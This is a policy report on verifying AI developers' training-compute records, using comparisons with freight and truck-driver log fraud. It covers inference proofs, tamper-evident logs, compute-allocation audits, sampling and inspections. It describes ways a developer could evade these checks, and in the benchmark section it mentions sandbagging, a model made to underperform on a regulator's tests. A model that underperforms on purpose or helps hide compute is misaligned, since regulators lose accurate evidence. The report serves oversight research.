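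The design covers only the main training phase of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token;
- reinforcement learning after the main phase;
- training spread over several data centres;
- traffic between chips in the same server.

These are large gaps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as mixture-of-experts models near the frontier, and they describe both that design and reinforcement learning as increasingly important. They start with dense models because those are the simplest case, and they think covering the missing types would require additions to the protocol rather than a new one. Until someone makes those additions, a developer could have a valid proof for the main phase of a run and only a log for the rest.

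### What a proof costs today

Proofs of inference are further along. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a particular answer came from it. Anthropic developed it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

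The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the measured costs:

| Item | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
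| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Overhead per chip compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues had listed 13 billion parameters as the largest scale for such proofs only five months earlier, so progress has been fast. But proving every answer would still take far too much computation. A company with 1,000 chips answering users' questions would need about 72,000 more. If an auditor asked for proofs of one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after the company had committed to all its answers, the extra computation would be about 7%.

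FlashProve covers inference, not training. Its proofs show which model gave an answer, but not how much compute was used to train it. They don't cover the backward pass or the weight updates, and training also involves far more tokens. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would need about 40 hours to prove the forward pass for a single training step of 16 million tokens. That estimate is for a model with 17 billion active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters, and its training took nearly a million steps.

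Proofs of inference could still help to audit a training record, because a developer may log secret training as inference. A random sample of proofs would show that the logged answers are genuine. But a few genuine answers would not explain a month of work on 10,000 chips, so the auditor would then have to work out how many chip-hours the logged answers needed and compare the result with the log, as in compute accounting.

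Other methods require less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the company commits to a record of the intermediate results and reveals a random sample of them. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but a small deviation can go undetected. Some processors and AI chips also support confidential computing, in which the hardware certifies what software it is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a way to prove that nobody has tampered with the code on AI chips. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and still needs to know what the certified code does and which data it received.

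### Which false entries the checks would expose

Outside measurement and recomputation, which here includes zero-knowledge proofs, have different strengths. The table below compares them, assuming that the methods work as intended.

| False or missing entry | Outside measurement | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Training logged as inference | Exposes it | Exposes it if the developer can't reproduce the answers it logged |
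| One model's training logged as another's | Probably misses it | Exposes it |
| Extra hours added to a genuine training run | Misses them if the chips were training something else | Shows how long the run should have taken |
| A block of steps removed from a run | Misses it if the developer declared training for that time | Misses it unless the sample includes the join or a network device recorded the traffic |
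| Undeclared job on a monitored chip | Raises an alarm | Has nothing to rerun |
| Undeclared job on an unmonitored chip | Misses it | Has nothing to rerun |

The two methods also improve each other. Kimpson notes that power readings put a much tighter limit on hidden compute when the auditor can rerun the declared work, because a rerun shows how much power that work should take. Measurement can also alert the auditor to work that has no log entry and therefore no commitments to check.

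Neither method can find an undeclared job on chips that nobody monitors, however many probes and valid proofs cover the listed ones.

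## What a developer could falsify that a carrier could not

A developer could train a model on its own chips and leave the whole run out of its records without any customer noticing. A carrier that left out a shipment would probably hear from the customer within days.

The table compares six kinds of false record. It assumes that the developer owns its cluster and that the carrier is moving goods for an honest customer.

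| False record | Could a carrier do the same? | What would expose the carrier | What would expose the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted run | Yes, by not reporting a shipment | The customer, who is missing the goods | Unexplained hours in a balance of the whole fleet, if the chips are on the list |
| Invented run | Yes, by reporting a delivery that never happened | The customer, who gets a bill but no goods | A request to rerun some of the steps |
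| Wrong label | Yes, by misdeclaring the cargo | An inspector who opens the container | Power readings, if the job was training logged as inference; otherwise a rerun |
| Wrong duration or utilisation | Yes for duration; utilisation has no counterpart | Times from the terminal at the other end, or an impossible speed | A rerun that shows how long the work should take |
| Redrawn run boundary | Partly, by splitting a load into several consignments | The total that the customer receives | A list of all jobs, with the checkpoints each one loaded and saved |
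| Log rewritten later | Only in its own database | Copies held by the customer, the terminals and customs | A fingerprint of the log that the developer handed over before the change |

Carriers could attempt nearly everything in the table, so they differ from developers mainly in the evidence that could expose them. A carrier's false report usually conflicts with a record another company already has, such as an order, a bill or a copy of the report. Much of the evidence against a developer exists only if someone arranged to collect it, and for power readings and early fingerprints, those arrangements must be in place before the run begins.

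### Why nobody misses an omitted run

Suppose a carrier collects 400 cartons in Milan and never reports the load. The warehouse in Zaragoza that ordered them will ask where they are, even without access to the carrier's records or any suspicion of fraud.

Suppose a developer omits a training run of 10^25 FLOP from its records. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this much training costs about $7 million. If goods worth that much disappeared, an owner or insurer would have a claim for them. Nobody has a similar claim against the developer, which paid for the chips and electricity itself and got the model it wanted. The regulator has missed a notification it did not know to expect, and the public may be exposed to a risk that nobody has assessed, but neither can discover the omission by counting what it has.

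The developer also timestamps its job records on its own servers, calculates utilisation with its training software, and stores both in its database. A carrier keeps its own times and logs too, but the terminal in Barcelona has a separate clock, and the customer can count the cartons. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company could provide some of these outside checks.

Some carriers also falsify records when nobody else observes the event and the customer loses nothing from a false entry, so carriers are not inherently more honest than developers.

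### Truck drivers' hours

American law limits truck drivers to 14 working hours a day, with a lower limit on driving, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that fatigued drivers are involved in up to 20% of bus and large-truck crashes.

Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks. A customer knows when a load arrived but not whether the driver rested on the way, and a driver who skips a break may well deliver sooner. The customer therefore has little reason to complain about a false logbook, which is the closest equivalent in freight to an unreported training run.

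On 18 December 2017, the US Department of Transportation began requiring nearly all semi-trucks to have electronic logging devices, which monitor drivers' hours and are harder to manipulate than paper logs. It had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared smaller carriers, which were more likely to have waited until the law required the devices, with eight large carriers that had installed them years earlier. The large carriers served as a control group because the new rule should have had little effect on them.

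According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Small carriers' crashes did not decrease and may have increased. Elking (2022) also found that the mandate did not reduce deaths in motor vehicle accidents.

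Enforcement clearly improved compliance. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, published in MH&L News, reports that the most serious hours violations fell by roughly 36% soon after the mandate took effect, and by more than 50% once the authorities enforced it strictly.

These figures may overstate the improvement, because inspectors find no violation in a successfully falsified log. But the increase in speeding suggests that much of the improvement was real, because a driver who could easily falsify the new logs would have had less reason to rush.

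Scott and colleagues call the result offense displacement, in which people commit fewer of the monitored offenses and more of the others. A developer under strict monitoring might similarly shift its effort to work that the accounting rule leaves out, such as training a powerful teacher model whose compute does not count toward the student model's total. The developer's records would be accurate, but the total would be a less useful guide to what that model can do.

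### False electronic logs

Electronic devices did not end the falsification of drivers' hours. On 12 November 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck safety, removed 133 devices from its register, the most it has ever removed at once. Lockridge reports in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (2026) that some device providers allegedly erased driving time and created false rest periods when carriers phoned a support line. Others allegedly uploaded false logs during roadside inspections.

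Some of the false logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles per hour, because someone had shortened the recorded driving time but could not change the distance. The travel-time rule catches such logs because an auditor can look up the distance on a map. The equivalent check on a training run compares its operations with its chip-hours, but a developer can change both figures, as in the false set of books, and the auditor has no independent source for the number of tokens used.

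FreightWaves' *Inside DOT’s New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* describes companies that invent a second driver to double the hours available to a truck. The total driving time may be correct, but some of it is recorded under the wrong name. Similarly, if a developer assigns part of a training run to another project, every chip-hour is recorded but the model's total is too low. FreightWaves also reports that some carriers edit logs from their offices, and that roadside inspectors cannot detect the edits.

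Part of the problem was that manufacturers had been allowed to certify their own devices since February 2016, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*, and some re-registered devices that the agency had revoked. The agency has since introduced a stricter review, and the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants independent certification. A regulator would take the same risk if it collected training records through software that the developer had written and approved.

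It is hard to tell how common false logs are. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) covers a three-day campaign in May in which inspectors checked 53,271 drivers across North America. They found 266 false duty records and 146 cases of device tampering serious enough to take the driver off the road, or about 0.5% and 0.3% of inspections. These rates leave out less serious cases and any falsification the inspectors missed.

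Carriers cited for tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). This association doesn't show that tampering causes crashes, but it could help inspectors decide which carriers to visit. A regulator might likewise give more attention to developers whose records have already failed a check.

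### Tamper-evident logs

One response to secret editing is to keep every earlier version of a record. The US safety board that investigates crashes has recommended an edit history for logging devices, saying it "can deter motor carrier personnel from making false entries", as quoted in Transflo's *More Stringent ELD Requirements Are Here, and More Are Coming* (2026). But a company that controls the database may be able to edit the history too.

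A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, even when the company that keeps the log is dishonest. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(fingerprint of entry n − 1, entry n)

Changing entry 400 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The chain alone is weak evidence, because the company could recalculate all of those fingerprints. It becomes useful when someone outside the company receives the latest fingerprint and records the time, which is called an outside timestamp.

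Suppose a developer sends a regulator its latest fingerprint every midnight. In June, the regulator asks for the record of a job that ended at noon on 3 March. If the developer changed the record after sending that night's fingerprint, the chain will no longer produce the fingerprint that the regulator holds. The developer could still have changed the record undetected in the twelve hours before. Hourly fingerprints would reduce this window to an hour at most.

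The timestamp works like the record time in freight data, which the recipient's database sets. It shows that the entry existed by that time, but not that the event time given in the entry is correct.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving one random event belongs to a chained log of 80 million events could require 800 megabytes of data. The paper's own design needs about 3 kilobytes. It arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, which auditors could also use to check training data, and requires the company to provide two kinds of proof.

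A membership proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. An incremental proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. For example, suppose a regulator holds one overall fingerprint from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven:

1. The company sends five smaller fingerprints, covering entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7.
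2. The regulator combines the first two to reconstruct the older overall fingerprint.
3. It combines all five to reconstruct the newer one.
4. If both match the fingerprints it holds, the first three entries have not changed.

Without incremental proofs, a company could abandon the old log and start a new one with a different history. It could also show different versions to different regulators, so either the regulators have to compare the fingerprints they receive, or the company has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

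The method is practical. Crosby and Wallach processed 1,750 events per second on one processor core, which should be more than enough for a scheduler's job records. Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*).

Such a log would make several of the changes described in earlier sections detectable. An AI developer could not delete 50 jobs and renumber the rest unnoticed after handing over the fingerprint. To correct a broken job record, it would have to add a new entry and leave the original in place.

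But the log cannot show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client, the person or program that submits entries, "could insert garbage". Their design relies on the client to submit the entry correctly and pass the resulting fingerprint to auditors. On a company's own cluster, the client is the scheduler, which the developer controls. The log would therefore show if an employee later deleted a job's entry, but not if the company had given the job a false name from the start.

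If the developer runs a job outside the scheduler and nobody records it, the job has no fingerprint in the log, and the log remains valid without it.

The design also needs at least one honest auditor and frequent checks. A company can safely change an entry that it knows nobody will ever examine.

Even with these limits, early fingerprints make lying harder because the developer has to choose its false story in advance. When a run begins, the developer may not know how often the chips will fail, which version it will release, or whether the total will exceed the threshold. If it could edit its records afterward, it would know all of this and could remove only the jobs that cause trouble.

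### What a developer finds hard to hide

In some respects, a carrier can falsify its records more easily than a developer can. A truck with undeclared cargo looks like any other truck and may be at an address for only an hour, while a large cluster stays in one building for years. Shavit argues in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that large training runs leave "a large physical and logistical footprint" because they need so many specialised chips. The organisations that run them are also generally large, and an inspector can find them again.

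Electricity is part of that footprint. Baker and colleagues note that AI data centres use unusually large amounts of power for their size, and that the biggest often have their own electrical substations or a power plant next door.

The chips come from a few suppliers, which makes new sales easier to track than old ones. Shavit notes that suppliers had already sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, and that these untracked chips limit how small a training run a monitoring system could reliably detect.

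A truck driver could falsify a paper logbook alone, but a developer would have to trust many people, because a large training run needs engineers to prepare the data, write the software and deal with failures. Baker and colleagues propose staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Interviews could help even when few employees know what the company filed, because an engineer can still say which model the team was training in March, and an inspector can compare the answer with the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how well people can lie.

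The developer's reputation and business can make even imperfect checks useful. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", which might gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. Suppose cheating gains the developer *G* if nobody detects it and costs it *L* if someone does. For a developer that cares only about the expected result, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection *p* satisfies:

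p > G / (G + L)

If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating, a detection chance just above 20% is enough to deter a developer. The chance has to be close to 100% if the developer expects the secret model to be worth far more than any penalty.

### Inferring compute from performance

A developer that hides a training run usually still wants to use the model, whereas smuggled vodka is gone once customers drink it. If the model is much better than expected from its declared compute, the regulator has a reason to question the developer's records.

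Erben and colleagues explain how a regulator could estimate a language model's training compute from its results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss on new text falls as its size, data and training compute increase, and the loss can help predict benchmark results. The regulator could work backwards, using the benchmark results to estimate the loss and the loss to estimate the compute.

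A simple scaling law has the form:

L = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and A and α are constants estimated from other models. Solving for compute gives:

C = (A / L)^(1/α)

With an illustrative α of 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. If a developer reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used twice as much, the regulator would have to detect that difference. A 5% error in the estimated loss would change the compute estimate by a factor of about 2.7. A tenfold under-report is easier to find because it corresponds to a loss difference of about 11%. This fits Erben and colleagues' suggestion of spot checks on models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold.

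Because training methods keep improving, constants even a year or two old will make an honest developer's compute look too high. Some models can also score higher without further training by using more computation on each answer (test-time compute), for example by working through a problem in steps or generating several answers and choosing the best. Training on data from a stronger model can have a similar effect, although the high score may then correctly point to compute that the accounting rule leaves out.

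A dishonest developer could also train or prompt the model to do badly on the regulator's tests (called sandbagging), or submit a weaker version than the one it uses. Benchmark results also depend on how the tester words the questions, and a model may fail a task it could do with better instructions. Erben and colleagues suggest using standard instructions and combining a wide range of benchmarks into a single score. This would reduce accidental errors, but a developer that knew the tests could still prepare for them.

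The relationship between compute and capabilities is uncertain. Shavit wrote in 2023 that scaling laws could not yet reliably predict a model's capabilities, and Erben and colleagues say the link between capabilities and compute from the main training phase has since weakened. A regulator could get a closer comparison from several models by the same developer, which probably share data and methods. But the developer also declares the compute for those models. If it understated every model's compute by the same factor, the new model would still fit the pattern.

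## Audit designs that combine company logs with outside checks

An auditor can rely less on the developer's own figures by checking the developer's log against evidence that someone else collects. Several recent proposals take this approach.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The proposal closest to arrival-and-departure reporting is the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and answering customers' requests. Third-party auditors, ideally with government support, would verify the reports.

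Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI, which it calls "pacing". The disclosures would show whether a company was keeping to a limit on research, so they cover the share of compute that goes to each use, whereas the thresholds in EU and Californian law are based on the total compute that goes into one model.

Auditors would have to check that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and rule out hidden compute. Lifland argues that a company could get around almost any restriction by defeating one of these checks, even if the restriction does not mention compute. For example, a rule might allow a company to use only older models for its own research. Auditors would have to know which model each internal job used, and they would miss a newer model running on a cluster they did not know about. Lifland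 reports "medium" confidence in the post, but this part of the argument seems right, and it applies equally to training thresholds.

### From job records to a public disclosure

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a four-step procedure: logging, classification, disclosure and an outside audit.

The company first builds a database that accounts for all the compute it uses, in GPU-hours. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the user, who may be an employee or a customer. The other fields depend on the work:

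| Type of work | Additional fields |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job; any jobs or agents that the job started |
| Answering customers | Model; tokens; transcript, if the company may keep it; whether the work feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same as for customers, plus any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Model; tokens; transcript, if the company may keep the input; the work that the monitor was checking |

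The links between jobs are the most useful addition to an ordinary scheduler's record. With them, an auditor could follow a training job back to the agent that launched it. But the entries for research and development, which include training, have no field for the model. To add up the compute behind one model, an auditor would have to use the code, datasets and links to work out which jobs belonged together. Dean and Larsen don't need that total, because their limit applies to a company's whole research effort. For a training threshold, the database would also need to list the checkpoints that each job loaded and saved.

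In the second step, the company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. A wrong conversion rate can distort the result even if every job record is accurate. Suppose a company does research on 20,000 new chips, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, and serves customers on 50,000 H100s. Research then takes half of its compute. If the company counts each new chip as only two H100s, research appears to take 44%.

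AI software and human reviewers then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. The company also estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that have not started work. In Dean and Larsen's example, the result is:

- capabilities research: 64%;
- serving customers: 19%, plus 2% that feeds back into training;
- classifiers that look for misuse: 4%;
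- other research: 4%;
- idle: 7%.

The third step is to publish these shares, for example every two weeks. The disclosure would also include the chip-conversion ratios, the methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Unlike Article 52 of the AI Act, a regular schedule gives a regulator a date on which to expect a report, whether or not the developer has declared a training run.

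In the last step, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, would give auditors extensive access, like that of privileged employees. The AI Futures Project suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, but it still prefers to have auditors inside the company.

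### A 6% error

Dean and Larsen argue that this baseline is "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Their diagram of the process marks seven attacks, five of them between the chips and the database. Those five would take place before the data reached an auditor who reads only the database.

They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under this pressure. This figure is a forecast, since companies have yet to set up this kind of audit. Larsen and Dean (2026) introduce the same proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

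If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, it may be good enough for pacing. Under the 15% cap on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean discuss, a company that cheated by the full 6 percentage points would reach 21%, which is two-fifths over the cap but far below the 66% in the example.

The same 6% margin is too wide for checking a training-compute threshold. In two weeks, 100,000 H100s supply 33.6 million chip-hours, and 6% of that is about two million. At 40% utilisation, those two million hours yield 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that hid this much in each of four consecutive disclosures would pass the EU threshold within eight weeks.

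### Sampling the log

A large company's database could grow by millions of entries a day, so an auditor would have to sample them. The chance of catching false entries depends heavily on how the auditor draws the sample. Suppose a two-week log for those 100,000 chips has one million entries, most of them tiny. Ten are false, each covering 33,600 chip-hours, so together they account for 1% of the compute. If every entry is equally likely to be picked, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including a false one.

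The auditor should instead pick chip-hours at random and check the entries that cover them, so that larger entries are more likely to be checked. As with random checks of training steps, 300 picks give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

If all 300 checks come back clean, the auditor can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the logged compute has a false entry. This is less reassuring for a larger fleet, because a training run of a given size takes up a smaller share of its compute. A run at the EU threshold takes about 3.3% of a quarter's chip-hours on 100,000 H100s, so about 91 checks would have a 95% chance of catching the run if the developer had mislabelled it. On 350,000 H100s, the run takes only 0.9%, and the auditor would need about 320 checks for the same chance.

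These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false entry in the sample. If the checks expose only half of them, the chance of catching at least one with 300 checks falls to 78%, and it takes about 600 checks to get back to 95%. Better evidence for each check, such as a rerun or the power readings that Kimpson tested, can therefore help as much as a larger sample.

Dean and Larsen also suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects classified as outside capabilities research, which the company would sample in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in that category really belonged to capabilities research, there would be a 96% chance that at least one description concerned a misclassified project. Readers might still not notice the misclassification, since the company would presumably write the descriptions.

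Checking existing entries cannot reveal entries that the developer never made. To find these gaps, the auditor can choose a random chip from an inspector's list and a random time, then ask the developer for the entry that covers them. If 1% of the fleet's chip-hours have no entry, 300 of these requests have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. This method is a sampled version of the capacity balance and, like it, does not cover unlisted chips.

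Finding unlisted chips requires inspectors. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes inspecting sites at random, as well as those a government finds suspicious. The paper is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that advocates an international agreement to prevent dangerous AI development. If the authorities know of 500 possible sites and inspect 50 at random, they have a 10% chance of visiting any particular site, but an 88% chance of visiting at least one of 20 that are training a model together. Splitting a run among many buildings therefore makes each one less conspicuous but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Inspectors also have to recognise what they find, and MIRI accepts that an evader can make this difficult with misleading network traffic.

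### An audit between parties that do not trust each other

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes an audit that rival governments could use to check compliance with an agreement without trusting each other's chips. Cankaya assumes that a government and its AI companies may work together to break the agreement, and that the other side may use the audit to steal their secrets.

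The audit works as follows:

1. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, sit on the links into and out of each group of servers. They send the verifier fingerprints of the traffic, but none of its content.
2. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of what each part was, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random and asks for the data behind them.
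4. The developer passes the data to a sealed environment inside its own data centre. Three separate sets of computers check the data against the fingerprints and the manifest, then rerun the work. The developer trusts one set, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
5. If the three agree, a minimal result leaves the building, such as a list of the fingerprints they checked.

The manifest is equivalent to Dean and Larsen's database, and the taps provide a second report of the same events. The developer and the verifier each record when the fingerprints arrive, so neither depends on the other's clock. An invented entry would need matching traffic, and traffic the developer left out of the manifest would still have fingerprints.

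The computers that rerun the work receive the inputs but not the claimed result, because a compromised machine could otherwise simply repeat it.

If the developer can't produce the data, it fails the check. If a rerun gives a different result, an investigation follows, and Cankaya proposes that both sides agree on the stages of that investigation in advance. If the developer could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, the audit would not deter cheating, but an agreement that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon collapse.

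As an optional check for hidden work, the verifier could fill the memory of a group of servers with random data and demand parts of it back within a deadline. A server secretly holding something else would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives, so it suits occasional use.

Cankaya expects totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, to be insufficient against covert AI development. Such totals reveal little about which model ran or what it was for, so the taps would have to capture evidence of every piece of work. This criticism would apply to a VCAD that only gave percentages. It applies less to an audit of training compute, because the law requires the total, although an auditor still needs evidence of individual jobs to test that total.

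Cankaya published the paper as a draft to invite corrections, and parts of the system do not exist yet. For example, nobody has built the recommended form of the filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic. The taps can expose undeclared work only if all the traffic leaving a group of servers can be explained, and Cankaya asks readers how feasible that is.

### Trade secrets and customers' privacy

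A developer could reasonably object that a log detailed enough to audit would reveal its research plans and its customers' conversations. Dean and Larsen make an exception for customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers the company does not keep. For those customers, the log omits the transcript and records only the account, model, tokens and chip time.

The exception protects customers, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest developer to hide other work. The token count limits how much the developer can hide. Processing 40 million tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 23 H100 hours at 40% utilisation. Even at a tenth of that utilisation it takes about 230 hours, so the developer would need to explain an entry of 5,000 hours.

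Auditors can also see more than the public does. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of some safety research but letting them withhold code that reveals a model's design. Auditors would see the complete records and decide what else to redact.

Cankaya's answer is stricter, since confidential data would never leave the data centre, even encrypted. But the verifier's computers would handle the developer's model and customer data inside the building, and Cankaya concedes that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The sealed environment might be as small as three server racks, so it would be practical to guard it far more heavily than the rest of the site.

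### Cost

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a cluster with $3 billion of hardware, that means under $300 million, and ideally under $30 million. Nobody can say whether the system would meet these targets until someone builds it.

Auditing a log takes less equipment but more people. If each disclosure required 300 checks and each check took one auditor a working day, auditing a disclosure every two weeks would take 30 auditors. Quarterly disclosures would need only about five, but a training run can finish within a quarter, so the auditors might find a false entry only after the developer had released the model. Software could do the simpler checks, such as confirming that a job's code and dataset exist and match its description.

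### The auditor's independence

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. An auditor who works inside the company every day may come to see problems from the company's side. A regulator could reduce both risks by assigning the auditors and giving two of them overlapping samples.

The AI Futures Project suggests something similar for a different task, assessing how dangerous a company's work is. Several assessors would each make an estimate, and the government would average the estimates using the same weights for every company. The project expects companies to press the assessors for favourable results, and admits that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure.

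Government auditors have a different conflict of interest, because a government might want to punish a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project argues that compute limits are less open to this abuse than judgements of risk, because the same limit applies to every company. Officials could still favour one company over another when they decide which projects count as capabilities research.

### Vague categories

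Dean and Larsen admit that "a crisp definition" of capabilities research is hard to give. Under their main rule, any work that makes AI more capable counts, even if it also improves safety. They don't think the exact definition matters much as long as a company can't use its other compute in ways that greatly improve its models.

That condition is hard to check. The AI Futures Project says most research will probably mix safety and capabilities work, and that companies know far more than a regulator about what each project is for. Casper and colleagues warn that such ambiguities create loopholes in compute accounting generally.

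One way to discourage mislabelling is to require companies to publish whatever they do with their safety compute. A company that hid capabilities research there would fund all of it but share the benefits with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a low requirement, such as 5% of compute, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities. However, researchers might keep their best methods out of work they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant.

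A company can also move work outside its own log, for example by paying another firm for AI-generated training data. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure explicitly state that the company is not using outside compute in this way and has not misclassified capabilities research. They worry most about these two practices because a company can slip into them without anyone deciding to lie, as staff look for work that improves the models without counting toward the limit.

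### Liability for false statements

An explicit statement also gives a court something to test. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to a channel with heavier liability, such as a company's financial reports.

Penalties under SB 53 go up to $1 million. If a false disclosure is worth $10 million to a developer and it risks only a $1 million fine, then by the earlier deterrence formula the chance of detection would have to exceed 91% before honesty paid better. If the developer risked losing $100 million instead, a chance of about 9% would be enough. Heavier liability can therefore deter false disclosures even when the audit sample is fairly small.

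Developers might reply that heavy penalties would punish honest mistakes, which are common in records of this size. Dean and Larsen's disclosure already includes an error estimate and a list of possible mistakes, and a law could reserve the largest penalties for companies that knew a figure was wrong. A company could then avoid those penalties if employees falsified the log without telling their managers. Dean and Larsen recognise this problem but expect a chief executive answerable for the disclosure to order thorough internal checks before publishing it.

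### Verifying inference first, or training as well

Researchers disagree about whether to verify inference or training first. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which shows that monitored chips run only permitted models, from training verification, which shows that training stays within agreed limits. Inference-only verification could support a complete pause on training. Training verification is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

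AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, proposes verifying inference first and training later. Cankaya gives a technical reason for this order. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests by itself, so taps on its outside links capture the important traffic. Verifying a large training run may require taps around an entire cluster, or taps fast enough to record the huge amounts of data its servers exchange.

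*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* supports the same order because it would give governments time to develop fuller verification. The paper describes several measures for monitored hardware, such as rerunning enough of the outputs that less than 0.01% of the outgoing traffic could carry hidden data. Any one of these measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and working around them would take at least a year. That estimate assumes that AI does not greatly speed up AI research in the meantime, but advocates of pacing want a slowdown largely because they expect it to.

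Lui sees some use in inference-only verification but warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on it. For auditing training-compute records, the warning seems justified. The laws in the EU and California permit large training runs and attach duties to them, so a regulator needs to know whether a declared run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP or twice as much. Proof that other chips were running only inference doesn't show how much compute the declared run used.

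Inference checks would still reduce the compute that an auditor has to examine by other means. In Dean and Larsen's example, serving customers and looking for misuse take up 25% of compute, leaving three quarters to be checked in other ways. After the slowdown they propose, these two uses would take up more than 60%. Inference checks alone would therefore cover a smaller share of compute at companies that devote more of it to training.
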